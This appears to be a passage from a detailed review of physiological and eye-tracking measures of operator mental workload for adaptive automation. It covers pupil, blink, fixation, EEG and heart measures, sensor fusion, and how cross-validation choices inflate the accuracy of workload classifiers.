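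A European project called CODA has gone further towards a complete system. It combines EEG with forecasts of traffic and of the controller's mental state, and proposes flights for an AI assistant to handle before workload peaks. Four controllers tried it in a realistic simulation in Madrid in March 2025. Bonelli (2025), in *Human-Machine Performance Envelope*, reports less stress and fatigue and fewer conflicts between aircraft at peak traffic, but no significant change in mental workload. The controllers were still learning the system and had to monitor the aircraft that the AI was handling. CODA's announcement of its final results, which also covers a workshop and an earlier small simulation, nevertheless lists workload among the improvements. With only four controllers, the Madrid trial would probably have missed all but a very large effect on workload.

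## Can eye tracking measure workload without touching the operator?

EEG electrodes and wristbands must stay in contact with the skin, but an eye tracker can sit below the operator's screen. It shines invisible infrared light at the face and films the eyes. Software uses the positions of the pupil and the light's reflection to calculate where the operator is looking. It also records the pupil's width and when the eyelids close. The operator usually has to look at a few known points first so the software can match eye positions to places on the screen.

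These signals are harder to interpret than to collect, because the eyes also respond to light and to whatever is on the screen.

### The pupil

Parasympathetic nerves activate the iris muscle that narrows the pupil, and sympathetic nerves activate the one that widens it. Mental effort shifts the balance towards the sympathetic side, as it does in the heart, so the pupil widens. Maggi's doctoral thesis, *Sensitivity of the spatial distribution of fixations*, describes experiments from 1966 in which Beatty and Kahneman asked people to remember between three and seven spoken digits. The pupil widened as people heard the digits and narrowed as they wrote them down, and longer sequences produced a larger change. When people heard a familiar name and had to recall the phone number, the pupil widened by 10 per cent within half a second.

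*Workload assessment for mental arithmetic tasks using the task-evoked pupillary response* confirmed, with an eye tracker that does not touch the person, that harder multiplications widen the pupil more. One of its measures compared pupil size during each calculation with pupil size just before the problem appeared. An air traffic controller's problems overlap, so an adaptive system would rarely have a baseline unaffected by other problems.

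Light affects pupil size much more than workload does. The pupil can narrow from about 8 millimetres across in the dark to about 2 in bright surroundings, so a glance from a dark radar display to a bright window could hide any effect of workload. Designers can keep the room and the screen at a constant brightness, but this is difficult when application windows open and close on the display. They can also predict how wide the pupil should be in the current light and subtract that from the measured width.

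A third approach measures rapid changes in pupil size rather than overall size. Mental effort produces small, abrupt widenings, whereas changes in lighting often produce larger, slower movements. The Index of Cognitive Activity and the Index of Pupillary Activity separate the fast part of the signal from the slow part and count the abrupt changes per second. This reduces the influence of gradual changes in light, but a flashing alarm could still produce a fast response. The tracker also has to measure the pupil precisely, but the pupil appears narrower when the operator looks away from the camera.

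### Blinks

People cannot see during a blink, so they tend to blink less when they have a lot to look at. Maggi describes an experiment by Boehm-Davis, Gray and Schoelles in which 64 students classified 9 or 18 objects on a radar display. The students suppressed blinks while taking in information and blinked more than usual once they had finished. Blinks also become shorter as visual load increases.

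Visual demand is the main confound when blinking is used to measure workload. A controller who is working out how to separate two aircraft, with nothing new to look at, has less reason to suppress blinks than one reading a crowded screen. People also often blink as they move their gaze from one instrument to another, and in a flight simulation that Maggi cites, pilots blinked more as navigation became harder. The same rise in workload could therefore increase or reduce blinking, depending on whether the operator is scanning the display or studying one part of it. A system could use its record of the current task to predict whether blinking will rise or fall with workload.

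Blinks are also infrequent. Someone who blinks 15 times a minute blinks only two or three times in ten seconds, which is too few to detect a moderate change in the rate.

### Fixations and saccades

When an operator scans a display, the eyes stay almost still for a fraction of a second (a fixation), then jump to the next place (a saccade). People take in visual detail during fixations, so a more difficult item should hold the gaze for longer. But an operator with more items to check may have to spend less time on each.

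De Greef, Lafeber and colleagues (2009), in *Eye Movement as Indicators of Mental Workload to Trigger Adaptive Automation*, tested several eye measures on a simplified naval workstation. Eighteen students identified ships and aircraft around their own vessel and dealt with any that turned hostile. The researchers created three levels of load by changing the number of tracks and how many of them were ambiguous or behaved unusually. Ratings every 100 seconds confirmed that the students experienced three different levels of workload. The researchers had usable eye data from 13 students:

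| Measure | Underload | Normal load | Overload |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average fixation on a track (milliseconds) | 249 | 288 | 335 |
| Average pupil diameter (millimetres) | 4.96 | 5.07 | 5.09 |

Fixation duration differed significantly between all three scenarios. The pupil was significantly smaller in the underload scenario than in the other two, but its size did not differ significantly between normal load and overload. Saccades did not become significantly shorter or slower. De Greef and colleagues had expected them to shorten because people under load may lose awareness of the edges of the display, and to slow because the eye muscles tire.

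The pupil widened by only 0.14 millimetres, or less than 3 per cent, between the quietest and busiest scenarios. A slight change in brightness could have the same effect. In the underload scenario, average fixation duration varied between people with a standard deviation of 113 milliseconds, more than the 86-millisecond difference between underload and overload. An average of 300 milliseconds might therefore indicate overload in one student and a quiet period in another, so either measure would need a baseline for each operator.

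The longer fixations may also have come from the ambiguous tracks rather than the operator's overall workload. The busier scenarios contained more of these tracks, and each probably took longer to interpret. Some studies of people monitoring unmanned vehicles have found shorter fixations under load, perhaps because the operators had to check more places in the same time. In Maggi's experiments with the video game Tetris, fixation duration did not change significantly.

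A designer therefore cannot assume that long fixations mean high workload. Calibration on the operator's own task could show whether fixations lengthen or shorten as workload rises, but only if that task always becomes harder in the same way. An air traffic controller might look longer at each aircraft when a few are on conflicting courses, and more briefly when there are many that are simple to handle. If both happened at once, average fixation duration might not change.

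Saccades may be more useful for detecting fatigue. Maggi cites a study by Di Stasi and colleagues in which 26 pilots flew simulated flights averaging 54 minutes in one group and 109 minutes in the other. The pilots' saccades slowed as they spent more time on the task and felt more tired. Measuring saccade speed could help an adaptive system recognise a tired operator whose taskload has not changed.

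### The spread of gaze

Some measures describe where all the fixations fall, rather than how long each one lasts. The entropy rate measures how unpredictably the gaze moves between areas that the researcher has marked on the display. It is hard to use when those areas move, as aircraft on a radar display do. The Nearest Neighbor Index avoids the problem because it uses only the positions of the fixations:

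Nearest Neighbor Index = observed mean distance / (0.5 × √(area / number of fixations))

The software finds the distance from each fixation to its nearest neighbour and averages these distances to get the observed mean. The denominator is the mean distance expected if the same number of fixations fell at random. An index of 1 therefore indicates a random pattern, a lower value indicates clustering, and a higher value indicates more even spacing.

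Suppose an operator makes 60 fixations on a screen of 1920 by 1080 pixels. The area is 2,073,600 square pixels, so the expected distance is 0.5 × √(2,073,600 / 60), or about 93 pixels. If the observed mean distance is 75 pixels, the index is 75 / 93, or 0.81, which indicates some clustering.

However, Maggi's formula uses the area of the polygon around the outermost fixations instead of the whole screen. If that polygon covered 60 per cent of the screen, the expected distance would be 72 pixels and the index 1.04, so the same fixations would look almost random. One stray glance at the corner of the screen could also enlarge the polygon and lower the index. A threshold is meaningful only if the system always defines the area the same way.

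*Sensitivity of the Spatial Distribution of Fixations* (2021), a journal article that reports two of the experiments in Maggi's thesis, tested how different demands affect the index. Thirty students played Tetris. Their fixations spread out when the pieces fell faster, and clustered when the researchers turned the game upside down so that the pieces rose from the bottom. Both changes raised workload scores on the NASA-TLX, but they moved the index in opposite directions.

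Di Nocera, Ranvaud and Pasquali (2015) suggest a possible explanation in *Spatial Pattern of Eye Fixations and Evidence of Ultradian Rhythms*. Spreading the gaze may help people respond quickly to new events anywhere on the display, while people picturing something in their minds tend to fix their eyes on one spot. If so, the index could help an adaptive system choose between slowing the flow of work and helping with a difficult spatial problem. But the index might not change if a task became both faster and more complicated.

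The index may also reflect the task rather than the workload. *Impact Of Automation And Task Load On Unmanned System Operator's Eye Movement* found that the fixation patterns of people driving an unmanned ground vehicle matched the experimental conditions, and suggests that each task may have its own eye movements. A new screen layout could therefore change the index even if the work was no harder. Designers can reduce this problem by calibrating the index separately for each layout, or by testing whether it follows difficulty on more than one layout. *Cognitive context detection in UAS operators using eye-gaze patterns on computer screens* (2016) took a step towards this by having 20 people carry out drone missions at three levels of difficulty on two screen designs.

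### Testing the index as a one-minute trigger

Researchers usually calculate the index over one minute, because it needs about 50 fixations to be reliable. In *Implementing dynamic changes in automation support using ocular-based metrics of mental workload*, Proietti Colonna, Capobianco and colleagues (2015) used the index to control help in a live game of Tetris. The help was a "ghost block" that showed where the falling piece would land. It appeared when the index moved more than one standard deviation above or below the player's baseline, and disappeared when the index returned to the normal range. Nineteen people played with this automatic help, without help, and with a ghost block they could switch on and off themselves.

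The researchers judged the system by how well the index stayed within its normal range after returning to it. Adaptive help improved this result for men but not for women, though the difference between the sexes fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.056). The women also scored lower in the game, which the researchers attribute partly to a lack of training. Players did no better in the game with adaptive help than with no help.

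This is weak evidence for the trigger because, as in the EEG experiments, the same index controlled the help and measured its success. The new block on the screen could also have changed the index directly, and the limits were so narrow that about one reading in three could fall outside them by chance.

Maggi then tested a stronger form of help, an autopilot that played the game. In the first experiment, 18 students switched it on and off themselves. In the hard version of the game, the index was high without the autopilot, but when the autopilot was available, the index was close to its level in the easy version. The students' NASA-TLX scores did not fall, however. While the autopilot was playing, they also had to watch for pieces that flashed white, so the index may have changed because they were doing a different visual task.

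The second experiment came closer to testing whether the index identifies the right moment to help. Thirty students played a hard version for 31 minutes, and the autopilot took over for a minute at a time on a preset schedule. Sometimes it came on after a minute in which the index was outside the player's normal range, and sometimes after one in which it was not. Maggi compared the minutes in which the schedule happened to match the index with those in which it did not. If the trigger worked, the index should have been in its normal range more often after a match. The difference was not significant (p = 0.069), but there were only 15 periods to analyse per player.

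Natural variation could make a suitable threshold even harder to find. Di Nocera and colleagues analysed the index from ten police pilots on a simulated flight and found that it rose and fell in cycles of roughly 6 to 17 minutes, which they interpret as a possible fluctuation in attention. Each pilot provided only 38 readings, which spanned several phases of flight, so some of the cycles may instead reflect changes in the task. Either way, an adaptive system might respond to a regular swing as if the operator needed help.

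Combining the spread of gaze with other measures may work better. *Eye-tracking analysis to assess the mental load of unmanned aerial system operators* (Russo, Cardoso Junior and Villani, 2025) reviews 26 studies. In one, by Monfort and colleagues, 20 people operated simulated drones, and a model classified their workload every minute with 78 per cent accuracy. The model used reaction time as well as pupil size, the spread of gaze and the irregularity of the signal, so it did not rely on the eyes alone.

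### Robots that respond to the pupil

In *Online Human Workload Detection for Behavior Adaptation in Autonomous Robot Teammates*, Aygun, Fu and colleagues at Tufts University describe a faster trigger they built that uses only pupil measurements. They tested it in a virtual-reality headset, which touches the operator but lets the experimenters control nearly all the light reaching the eyes.

The system first measures how each person's pupil responds to light. The headset shows a black screen for ten seconds, then brightens it to white in 18 steps of two seconds each, and software fits a curve to the pupil's response. During the task, the software subtracts the curve's predicted pupil size from the measured size, smooths the difference, squares it and smooths it again. The threshold for high workload is the mean of this signal plus two standard deviations, calculated from a five-minute practice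 task that gradually becomes harder. Every 30 seconds, the system reports high workload if the signal exceeded the threshold at any point in that period.

Squaring the difference between the measured and predicted pupil size makes large changes stand out, but it also removes their direction. If the curve predicts a pupil of 4.0 millimetres, measurements of 4.3 and 3.7 both give a squared difference of 0.09, although mental effort should widen the pupil. Errors in the light correction could therefore look like workload. Such errors are likely when the scene suddenly darkens, because the system learned only from a brightening screen and the pupil widens more slowly than it narrows.

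In the experiment, pairs of people worked with two robots on a simulated space station. They had to mark rock formations on a map while keeping the station's power tubes working. When a tube was damaged, a person had to switch it off, a robot had to fix it, and a person had to switch it on again. The robots normally patrolled the station and reported which wing contained a damaged tube. When either person's workload reading was high, the robots switched to another mode for at least 30 seconds. In this mode, a robot that found a damaged tube named the exact tube, waited beside it and reminded the people to come.

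Each pair did one ten-minute trial with adaptive robots and one with ordinary robots, in counterbalanced order. Of the 24 pairs, 13 provided usable data:

| Average result | Ordinary robots | Adaptive robots |
|---|---|---|
| Tubes repaired | 4.5 | 8.5 |
| Tubes broken | 12.2 | 9.2 |
| Final station health | 37 | 48 |
| Rock formations marked correctly | 16.6 | 20.2 |

The first three differences were significant, but the improvement in the map task was not. The adaptive robots clearly helped with repairs, but it is much less clear that this was because they responded to workload, since anyone looking for a damaged tube would benefit from knowing its exact location.

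The robots were also in adaptive mode for 80 per cent of the time, on average. One reason may be that a high reading from either person was enough to trigger it. If the two people's readings were independent, each would have to be high only 55 per cent of the time to produce that figure. Aygun and colleagues argue that keeping the robots in adaptive mode permanently would have worked less well, because the robots would have stopped looking for new damage, but they did not test this or include a yoked control.

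The researchers excluded eight pairs because of technical problems and three more because neither person's reading ever crossed the threshold. These three pairs had received the same robot behaviour in both trials, so including them would probably have reduced the average benefit. Their readings also suggest that the short practice task did not set comparable thresholds for everyone. The study reports no separate workload measure to show whether these people found the work easier.

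### Event cameras

An ordinary camera records a complete picture at fixed intervals, so a fast eye movement can blur or fall between two pictures. Each pixel of an event camera records a change in brightness as it happens, with microsecond precision. *EveLoad* (Lu, Guan and colleagues, 2026) used an event camera to record 20 people while a target moved around a screen.

The task had six levels. Participants looked at a dot, judged whether a letter was an H, or judged whether it matched the previous letter, each at a slow and a fast pace. The researchers spread the targets over the same area at every level so that a model could not identify the level from where people looked. Few gaze studies include this useful control for screen layout.

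A neural network identified the correct level about 96 per cent of the time, compared with 17 per cent for guessing. Accuracy was almost the same whether the researchers trained a separate model for each person or one model on everyone. But in both cases, the training and test data came from the same recordings, so the network may have learned incidental differences between recordings. Lu and colleagues tested it only on people whose data they had used to train it.

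The six levels also differed in the eye movements they required, not only in mental effort. The eyes had to jump twice as often at the fast pace, and a dot requires different eye movements from a small letter. The experiment shows that an event camera can record enough detail to tell the tasks apart. However, as with the EEG models, the labels described the taskload rather than each person's workload.

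### Cameras that watch drivers

Many new cars already have a camera pointed at the driver's face. The EU's General Safety Regulation has required a drowsiness warning in all new cars since July 2024 and a distraction warning since July 2026, but it does not require either system to measure workload.

The distraction system checks where the driver is looking. At 50 kilometres an hour or faster, it must warn a driver who keeps looking down, for example at a phone in their lap, for more than 3.5 seconds. Between 20 and 50 kilometres an hour, the limit is six seconds. These limits are easier to set than a workload threshold because a driver looking at their lap cannot see the road properly, whatever their mental state.

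The drowsiness system must respond when the driver reaches a high level on a standard sleepiness scale. The manufacturer can estimate that level from steering instead of a camera. A common camera-based measure is PERCLOS, the percentage of time the eyelids are at least 80 per cent closed. PERCLOS may not be the most sensitive measure. Russo and colleagues describe a study of ten sleep-deprived volunteers in which the irregularity of eye movements tracked the decline in performance more closely than PERCLOS did.

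A driver can be overloaded without triggering either warning. Someone working through a difficult problem on a hands-free call may be wide awake and looking straight ahead, so a distraction system would treat them as attentive. Their gaze may even stay closer to one spot than usual, as Di Nocera and colleagues note of people picturing something in their minds.

The same camera could supply some of the data for a workload estimate, but the software would need to account for changing daylight, traffic and differences between drivers. The EU rules require the warning systems to delete their data immediately after processing, so a manufacturer could not simply use them to build a personal baseline over weeks of driving.

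## When several measures are recorded at once, do they agree?

An adaptive system could record an operator's eye, heart and brain activity at the same time and check each measure against the others. This works only if the measures respond to the same thing. Few experiments can show whether they do, because most record only one or two kinds of signal or have too few participants to tell how closely the signals are related.

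### Five kinds of sensor and 150 people

Matthews, Reinerman-Jones and colleagues ran a much larger test in *The Psychometrics of Mental Workload* (2015), with 150 people completing four scenarios with a simulated unmanned ground vehicle. Participants looked for threatening people in a video feed, looked for changes in the symbols on a map, or did both at once. The researchers recorded EEG, the heart's electrical activity and eye movements. They also used ultrasound to measure the speed of blood flow in the brain's arteries, and near-infrared light to measure oxygen at the front of the brain. Participants also rated their workload.

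Each measure was reliable, giving consistent readings for the same person, and several changed with the demands of the task. But they did not all respond to the same demands. Fixation duration and one EEG index showed whether people were doing one task or two. Several other measures distinguished the map task from the video task but were less good at detecting the addition of a second task. Heart rate variability, for example, was lower in the map task than in the video task, but doing both at once did not affect it. A system relying on it could have missed the addition of a second task.

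The researchers then used factor analysis to look for a general workload factor. This method groups measures that tend to rise and fall together from person to person, and treats each group as a sign of one underlying quantity, called a factor. If all the sensors measured a single quantity, workload, their measures should form one large group.

The measures did not agree. Reinerman-Jones, Matthews and colleagues (2014) report in *Psychophysiological Metrics For Workload Are Demand-Sensitive But Multifactorial* that the same experiment produced several factors, each tied to a single bodily system. For instance, EEG measures correlated with other EEG measures but not with heart or eye measures. The ratings were also largely independent of the sensor measures, as Matthews and colleagues note in their 2019 paper on rating scales.

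Lasting differences between people's bodies could explain part of this. A very fit person may have high heart rate variability in every scenario, which would make the measure reliable even if it did not reflect workload. However, the researchers also analysed how much each person's readings changed between low and high workload, which removes such constant differences. In this analysis, heart rate variability and oxygen at the front of the brain formed a factor, which the researchers interpret as effort. But only those two measures defined it, so there was still no evidence of a general workload factor.

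An adaptive system has a slightly different problem because it follows one person over time. Two measures could rise and fall together from minute to minute within each operator and still be unrelated across operators. Matthews and colleagues acknowledge in the 2019 paper that the evidence for agreement may be stronger in studies that compare people with themselves. The 150-person experiment compared whole scenarios, so it does not rule out minute-to-minute agreement within each operator.

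### Right about the group, wrong about the operator

A measure can pass the usual test, a difference between group averages, and still mislead about individuals. One reason is the scatter in single readings. Another is that people differ in which signals respond. Suppose four operators move from an easy task to a hard one, with these invented results:

| Operator | Rise in heart rate (beats per minute) | Rise in frontal theta (%) |
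|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | 24 |
| B | 8 | 0 |
| C | 0 | 24 |
| D | 0 | 0 |
| Average | 4 | 12 |

Both averages rise, so a researcher studying a large group of people like these would find that both measures detect workload. But an operator whose heart speeds up is no more likely than anyone else to show extra theta. A system using heart rate would help A and B, and one using theta would help A and C. Neither would help D, who may be coping easily or struggling without showing it in either signal. Matthews, Reinerman-Jones and colleagues therefore advise caution in using several measures together, especially when judging an individual operator.

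### Which sensor comes out best?

If the measures are not interchangeable, a designer has to choose between them. Several researchers have compared them directly. *Comparison Of Multiple Physiological Sensors To Classify Operator State* (Taylor, Reinerman-Jones and colleagues, 2010) recorded EEG, heart activity and eye movements in six multitasking scenarios to find the best trigger for automation. EEG showed the most promise.

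Hoepf, Middendorf and colleagues (2015), in *Physiological Indicators of Workload in a Remotely Piloted Aircraft Simulation*, came to nearly the opposite conclusion. Six people used the cameras of simulated drones to follow one or two men on motorcycles, while answering spoken questions such as how long a flight would take. Each person did 32 trials over four days. The second target made the work much harder:

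| Measure | One target | Two targets | Significant difference? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Performance score (out of 1,000) | 874 | 688 | Yes |
| NASA-TLX score | 32 | 55 | Yes |
| Heart rate (beats per minute) | 70.0 | 71.4 | No |
| Heart rate variability (index) | 0.0555 | 0.0517 | Yes |
| Blink duration (milliseconds) | 110 | 101 | Yes |
| Blinks per minute | 21.7 | 16.3 | No |
| Pupil diameter (millimetres) | 3.84 | 4.09 | Yes |

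The task was also harder when the targets rode through the city instead of open country, and heart rate variability and blink duration changed significantly then too. Blink rate fell significantly on the city routes, though only by about one blink a minute, while its drop of more than five a minute with a second target was not significant. The smaller drop must have been more consistent across the six participants. With so few people, whether a measure appears to work can depend more on the consistency of the change than on its size.

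Pupil size may have responded to screen brightness as well as workload. Haze over the simulated town did not affect performance or ratings, but it made the pupil 0.19 millimetres smaller, nearly as large a change as the 0.25 millimetres that the second target produced. The researchers measured the screen and found that the hazy scenes were almost twice as bright as the clear ones.

EEG did worst. Alpha power usually falls under load, but it rose at several electrodes when there were two targets. Hoepf and colleagues think eye movements contaminated the EEG, because participants had to keep looking back and forth between two video feeds. The comparison between city and country routes depended on how they cleaned the data. In the full recording, theta was lower on the city routes at one electrode. After they removed stretches with blinks or large eye movements, theta was higher on the city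 routes at two other electrodes, as expected under higher workload.

Hogervorst, Brouwer and van Erp (2014), in *Combining and comparing EEG, peripheral physiology and eye-related measures*, designed their experiment to exclude such problems. Fourteen people watched a series of letters and pressed one of two keys for each. In the easy version, they looked for an x. In the hard version, they looked for a letter that matched the one two places earlier. The screen and the number of key presses were the same in both, and participants sat as still as they could. The researchers trained a model for each person on three sessions, then tested whether it could classify two-minute blocks from a fourth as easy or hard, where guessing would be right half the time.

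| Sensors | Blocks classified correctly |
|---|---|
| Heart | 61% |
| Skin conductance | 63% |
| Breathing | 70% |
| Heart, skin and breathing together | 75% |
| Pupil and blinks | 75% |
| EEG | 86% |
| EEG with heart, skin and breathing | 89% |
| EEG with pupil and blinks | 91% |

EEG was significantly better than the other kinds of sensor, and a single electrode towards the back of the head did about as well as all seven.

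The poor result for the heart is surprising, because heart rate was among the measures most strongly linked to workload when the same team compared group averages in essentially the same data. The likely explanation is that heart rate fell considerably during the experiment. Suppose a person's heart rate is at first 70 beats per minute in easy blocks and 73 in hard ones, so the model sets its cut-off at 71.5. If both values drop by 4 before the last session, to 66 and 69, the model will classify every block as easy, even though an average over all the sessions would still show the 3-beat difference. Adding elapsed time to the models' inputs improved accuracy for heart, skin and breathing together by 9 percentage points, which supports this explanation.

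The results also depended on the task. In the letter experiment, easy and hard blocks looked the same on screen, so differences in visual demand could not help the eye measures. In the drone experiment, the second target came with a second video feed, which gave operators more to look at and degraded the EEG. The most useful sensor may also change within one job. Hoepf and colleagues cite a 1998 flight study by Hankins and Wilson in which eye activity followed workload in visually demanding segments, heart rate in segments that relied heavily on instruments, and EEG during mental calculation.

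The way researchers analyse each signal can also favour one sensor. Hoepf and colleagues tested 49 EEG measures separately, while Hogervorst and colleagues let a model combine as many as 966 EEG values but gave it only one value for pupil size. Such differences may help explain why no family of measures leads by much across the literature. *A Systematic Review of Physiological Measures of Mental Workload* (2019), which covers 91 studies, found a significant link with workload 76 per cent of the time for heart and circulation measures, 73 per cent for EEG and 67 per cent for eye movements. These percentages count any significant link, so they do not show how well a measure would classify one person's workload.

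### What a disagreement can mean

Two workload measures dissociate when they move differently as the task changes. Hancock (2017), in *Whither Workload?*, distinguishes insensitivity, in which one measure does not change, from cases in which two measures move in opposite directions. Performance, ratings and physiology can each indicate a heavier load, a lighter load or no change, which makes 27 possible patterns, and all three indicate a heavier load in only one. Hancock suspects that agreement looks more common than it is because researchers tend to leave out results that don't fit a coherent account.

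Measures may disagree because some readings are faulty, like those affected by the haze and the eye movements in the drone experiment, which would have led to the wrong conclusion if taken at face value. Measures also cover different periods. A reaction time reflects one moment, while a rating may cover the previous ten minutes, so the two can disagree even if both are accurate. If these problems explain most disagreements, designers should clean the signals, match the time periods and then combine the sensors to better estimate the same quantity.

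But better instruments would probably not remove all the disagreement. Matthews and colleagues (2019) describe four simulation studies that used several sensors to study work such as controlling a nuclear plant or operating unmanned vehicles. Harder conditions always raised the workload ratings and at least one physiological measure, but the physiological pattern differed each time. Greater demands sometimes lowered heart rate variability and sometimes raised it. In the nuclear simulation, people gave the highest workload ratings to detecting changes in gauges, but checking the controls was the hardest task as measured by blood flow in the brain and the interval between heartbeats.

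Disagreement between ratings and performance is easier to explain if people have several limited resources and tasks draw on them in different proportions. Yeh and Wickens (1984), in *Why Do Performance and Subjective Workload Measures Dissociate?*, found in three experiments that ratings depend mainly on how many tasks a person does at once, while performance is more sensitive to whether those tasks compete for the same resource. Reading a map and watching a video feed both need the eyes, so doing them together might harm performance more than reading a map while listening to the radio, even if people rated the two combinations as about equally demanding.

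Marshall and Bartels (2005), in *Cross-Validation of Indicators of Cognitive Workload*, compared the NASA-TLX, the predictions of a computer model of human thinking and an index of rapid pupil changes for 16 people doing a simplified air traffic task. They similarly concluded that the three seemed to capture different aspects of workload.

If there are several kinds of load, combining the sensors into one score can hide changes that a system needs to detect. Suppose a controller's visual load rises from 40 to 80 while the load from spoken messages falls from 80 to 40. The average stays at 60, so a system using it would do nothing, although the controller might benefit from a simpler display. Separate estimates would show what had changed and which task to take over. But they require sensors that respond to one kind of load and not the other, and the 150-person experiment found factors that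 matched bodily systems, which need not correspond to particular mental resources.

A dissociation between measures may also indicate how the operator is coping, a possibility that Hancock and Matthews later explored. If performance stays level while signs of effort increase, the operator may be compensating for a harder task and have little capacity left. If performance and effort both fall, the operator may have given up or accepted a lower standard. If performance falls but the operator's rating does not change, the operator may not have noticed the decline. Averaging the measures would hide these differences, so an adaptive system should use the pattern across them.

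Disagreements between measures are hard to interpret. Matthews and colleagues point out that performance and rated workload can rise together when a task is engaging, as in a video game, so extra effort does not always mean the operator needs help. A loose electrode can also make effort appear to rise while performance stays level. Before a system acts on a disagreement, its designers need evidence that both measures are valid for that task and that operator.

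### When a second sensor helps

Combining several sensors into one estimate is known as sensor fusion. Whether it helps depends on how good each sensor is and whether the sensors make the same mistakes. Suppose a sensor's average reading differs between easy and hard work by one standard deviation of its single readings. A cut-off halfway between the averages would misclassify 31 per cent of readings, if they are normally distributed. The table shows what would happen if the system averaged this sensor with another whose readings scatter just as widely:

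| Second sensor | Readings misclassified |
|---|---|
| None | 31% |
| Equally good, with unrelated errors | 24% |
| Equally good, with similar errors (correlation of 0.8) | 30% |
| Does not respond to workload | 36% |

A second sensor adds almost nothing to a workload estimate if it makes nearly the same errors as the first, and it makes the estimate worse if it does not respond to that operator's workload. In the invented group of four operators, averaging heart rate and theta would help with A but dilute the only useful signal for each of B and C. A model can avoid this by learning how to weight each sensor for each person, but it needs enough data from that person.

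Measured gains from fusion vary widely. In the letter experiment, adding eye data to EEG raised accuracy from 86 to 91 per cent. Hogervorst and colleagues tested the models on only 56 blocks in total, so the gain was just three blocks (51 correct instead of 48) and was not significant. Fusion helped no more when they repeated the analysis with 30-second segments and with smaller differences in difficulty, where lower accuracy left more room for improvement.

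More recently, Cao and colleagues found a larger gain in their card-game study, where adding eye data to heart data raised balanced accuracy by 0.16. Their model started with a weaker signal, so it had more room to improve. Players could also look where they wanted, so their eye movements may have reflected how they were playing as well as how hard they were working.

Among the 150 vehicle operators, the results suggest that different kinds of measure can complement each other. Four questionnaire scores and three physiological measures together explained 40 per cent of the variation in how accurately people detected changes on the map. Of those 40 percentage points, 20 could be explained only by the questionnaires, 8 only by the physiological measures, and 12 by either set. These figures may be somewhat too high, because the analysis used physiological measures already linked to performance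 in the same data. The analysis also compared people's overall performance and did not test whether the measures could detect when someone needed help. A live system would not have the questionnaire scores in time.

The method of combining the data made little difference in the letter experiment. The researchers first gave all the measurements to one model, then tried making a separate estimate from each measurement and averaging the results. For example, if heart rate gives a 20 per cent probability of high workload, skin conductance 60 per cent and blink rate 50 per cent, the average is 43 per cent and the system reports low workload. The researchers expected averaging to stop the hundreds of EEG values from outweighing the single value for pupil size, but it tended to work slightly less well and gave more influence to less accurate signals.

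Combining measures might help more in real work, but sometimes for the wrong reason. Hogervorst and colleagues point out that, with air traffic controllers, a breathing sensor could improve the workload estimate by indirectly detecting speech. A microphone would detect speech more easily, and the designers would then know what they were measuring.

A second sensor can also help to interpret the first without contributing to the workload estimate, so the two need not agree about workload. In the drone experiment, light-meter readings accounted for the narrowing of the pupil in haze, and eye-movement records helped to account for the rise in alpha. A live system could use these data to ignore pupil size for a few seconds after the screen brightens, or to discard EEG recorded during large eye movements.

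## Do real-time estimates hold for new people, new tasks and real work?

Researchers train models to estimate workload from sensor readings, using ground-truth labels taken from a questionnaire, the difficulty of the task or the operator's performance. A model can match these labels very accurately in the laboratory and still fail with a different operator, task or workplace.

### What the model learns to reproduce

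Das, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025), in *A Systematic Review of Ground-Truth Labeling and Prediction*, reviewed 75 studies that used machine learning to estimate workload. In 41 of them, the workload labels came from objective sources, such as task difficulty. In 21, they came from people's own ratings on scales such as the NASA-TLX. The rest used fixed rules, automatic grouping of the data, or a mix of ratings and objective measures. The review found no agreed standard for these labels.

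A model trained on a questionnaire inherits the questionnaire's faults. Suppose an operator rates a 15-minute session at 50, although it included a five-minute peak. If the software cuts the recording into two-second epochs, all 450 epochs, including those from the peak, are labelled 50. The model may produce a new estimate every two seconds, but its training labels don't indicate when the peak occurred. It may still learn to tell an easy session from a hard one, which is roughly what Das and colleagues expect of models trained this way.

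Labels taken from task difficulty change at the right moment, but they are the same for everyone, and a model trained on them may only learn to recognise the task, as with the newer EEG models. Das and colleagues describe a 2018 experiment by Zhao and colleagues in which a model reached 95 per cent accuracy within one level of difficulty, 72 per cent across levels and 54 per cent across tasks. (Their discussion section gives the lowest figure as the result across difficulties, so it is not quite certain which change did the most damage.)

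One way to improve the labels is to take each person's ability into account. McKendrick and colleagues did this in 2019 with a Rasch model, a method from educational testing that estimates the difficulty of a task and the ability of a person on the same scale:

Probability of success = 1 / (1 + e^(difficulty − ability))

If a task has a difficulty of 1, someone with an ability of 2 should succeed 73 per cent of the time and someone with an ability of 0 should succeed 27 per cent of the time. The same version of the task could therefore count as low workload for the first person and high workload for the second. Das and colleagues report that models trained on these labels did better than models trained on difficulty alone and transferred better to other people and tasks. But the method infers ability from performance, so it cannot identify someone who succeeds only through great effort.

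### How testing inflates accuracy

Researchers usually test a model on data that they kept out of its training, and the result depends heavily on which data they keep out. A five-minute recording of hard work contains 150 two-second epochs, and a random split puts some of them in the training set and their immediate neighbours in the test set. Neighbouring epochs resemble each other for many reasons besides workload. An electrode may have shifted slightly, or the participant may have started to squint because of tired eyes. The model can learn to recognise that part of the recording and label the test epochs correctly without measuring workload.

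White and Power (2023), in *k-Fold Cross-Validation Can Significantly Over-Estimate True Classification Accuracy*, showed this by scrambling the labels. They used EEG from 15 people who had watched film clips chosen to produce different emotions, and cut each clip's recording into 185 one-second pieces. They then swapped the labels of half the clips, so the labels were no longer related to emotion. When they split the pieces at random between training and test sets, a model still predicted the scrambled labels for 92 per cent of the pieces in one comparison, slightly better than its accuracy with the true labels. When they kept all the pieces from a clip in the same set, accuracy with scrambled labels was generally close to the 50 per cent expected from guessing.

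The data in that experiment concerned emotion, but Schroeder, Fairclough and colleagues (2025), in *The impact of cross-validation choices on pBCI classification metrics*, found the same problem with workload. They combined EEG from 74 people in three experiments, all of which used memory tasks like the one in Hogervorst and colleagues' comparison of sensors. The models had to distinguish two levels of difficulty from two-second epochs that did not overlap. The table shows average accuracy for two of the four models, tested in four ways on the same data:

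| Training and test data | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Train on the first block, test on the later ones | 65.7% | 65.9% |
| Leave out one whole block at a time | 67.4% | 69.8% |
| Leave out a tenth at a time, ignoring the blocks | 72.7% | 81.8% |
| Shuffle all epochs, then leave out a tenth at a time | 74.6% | 85.2% |

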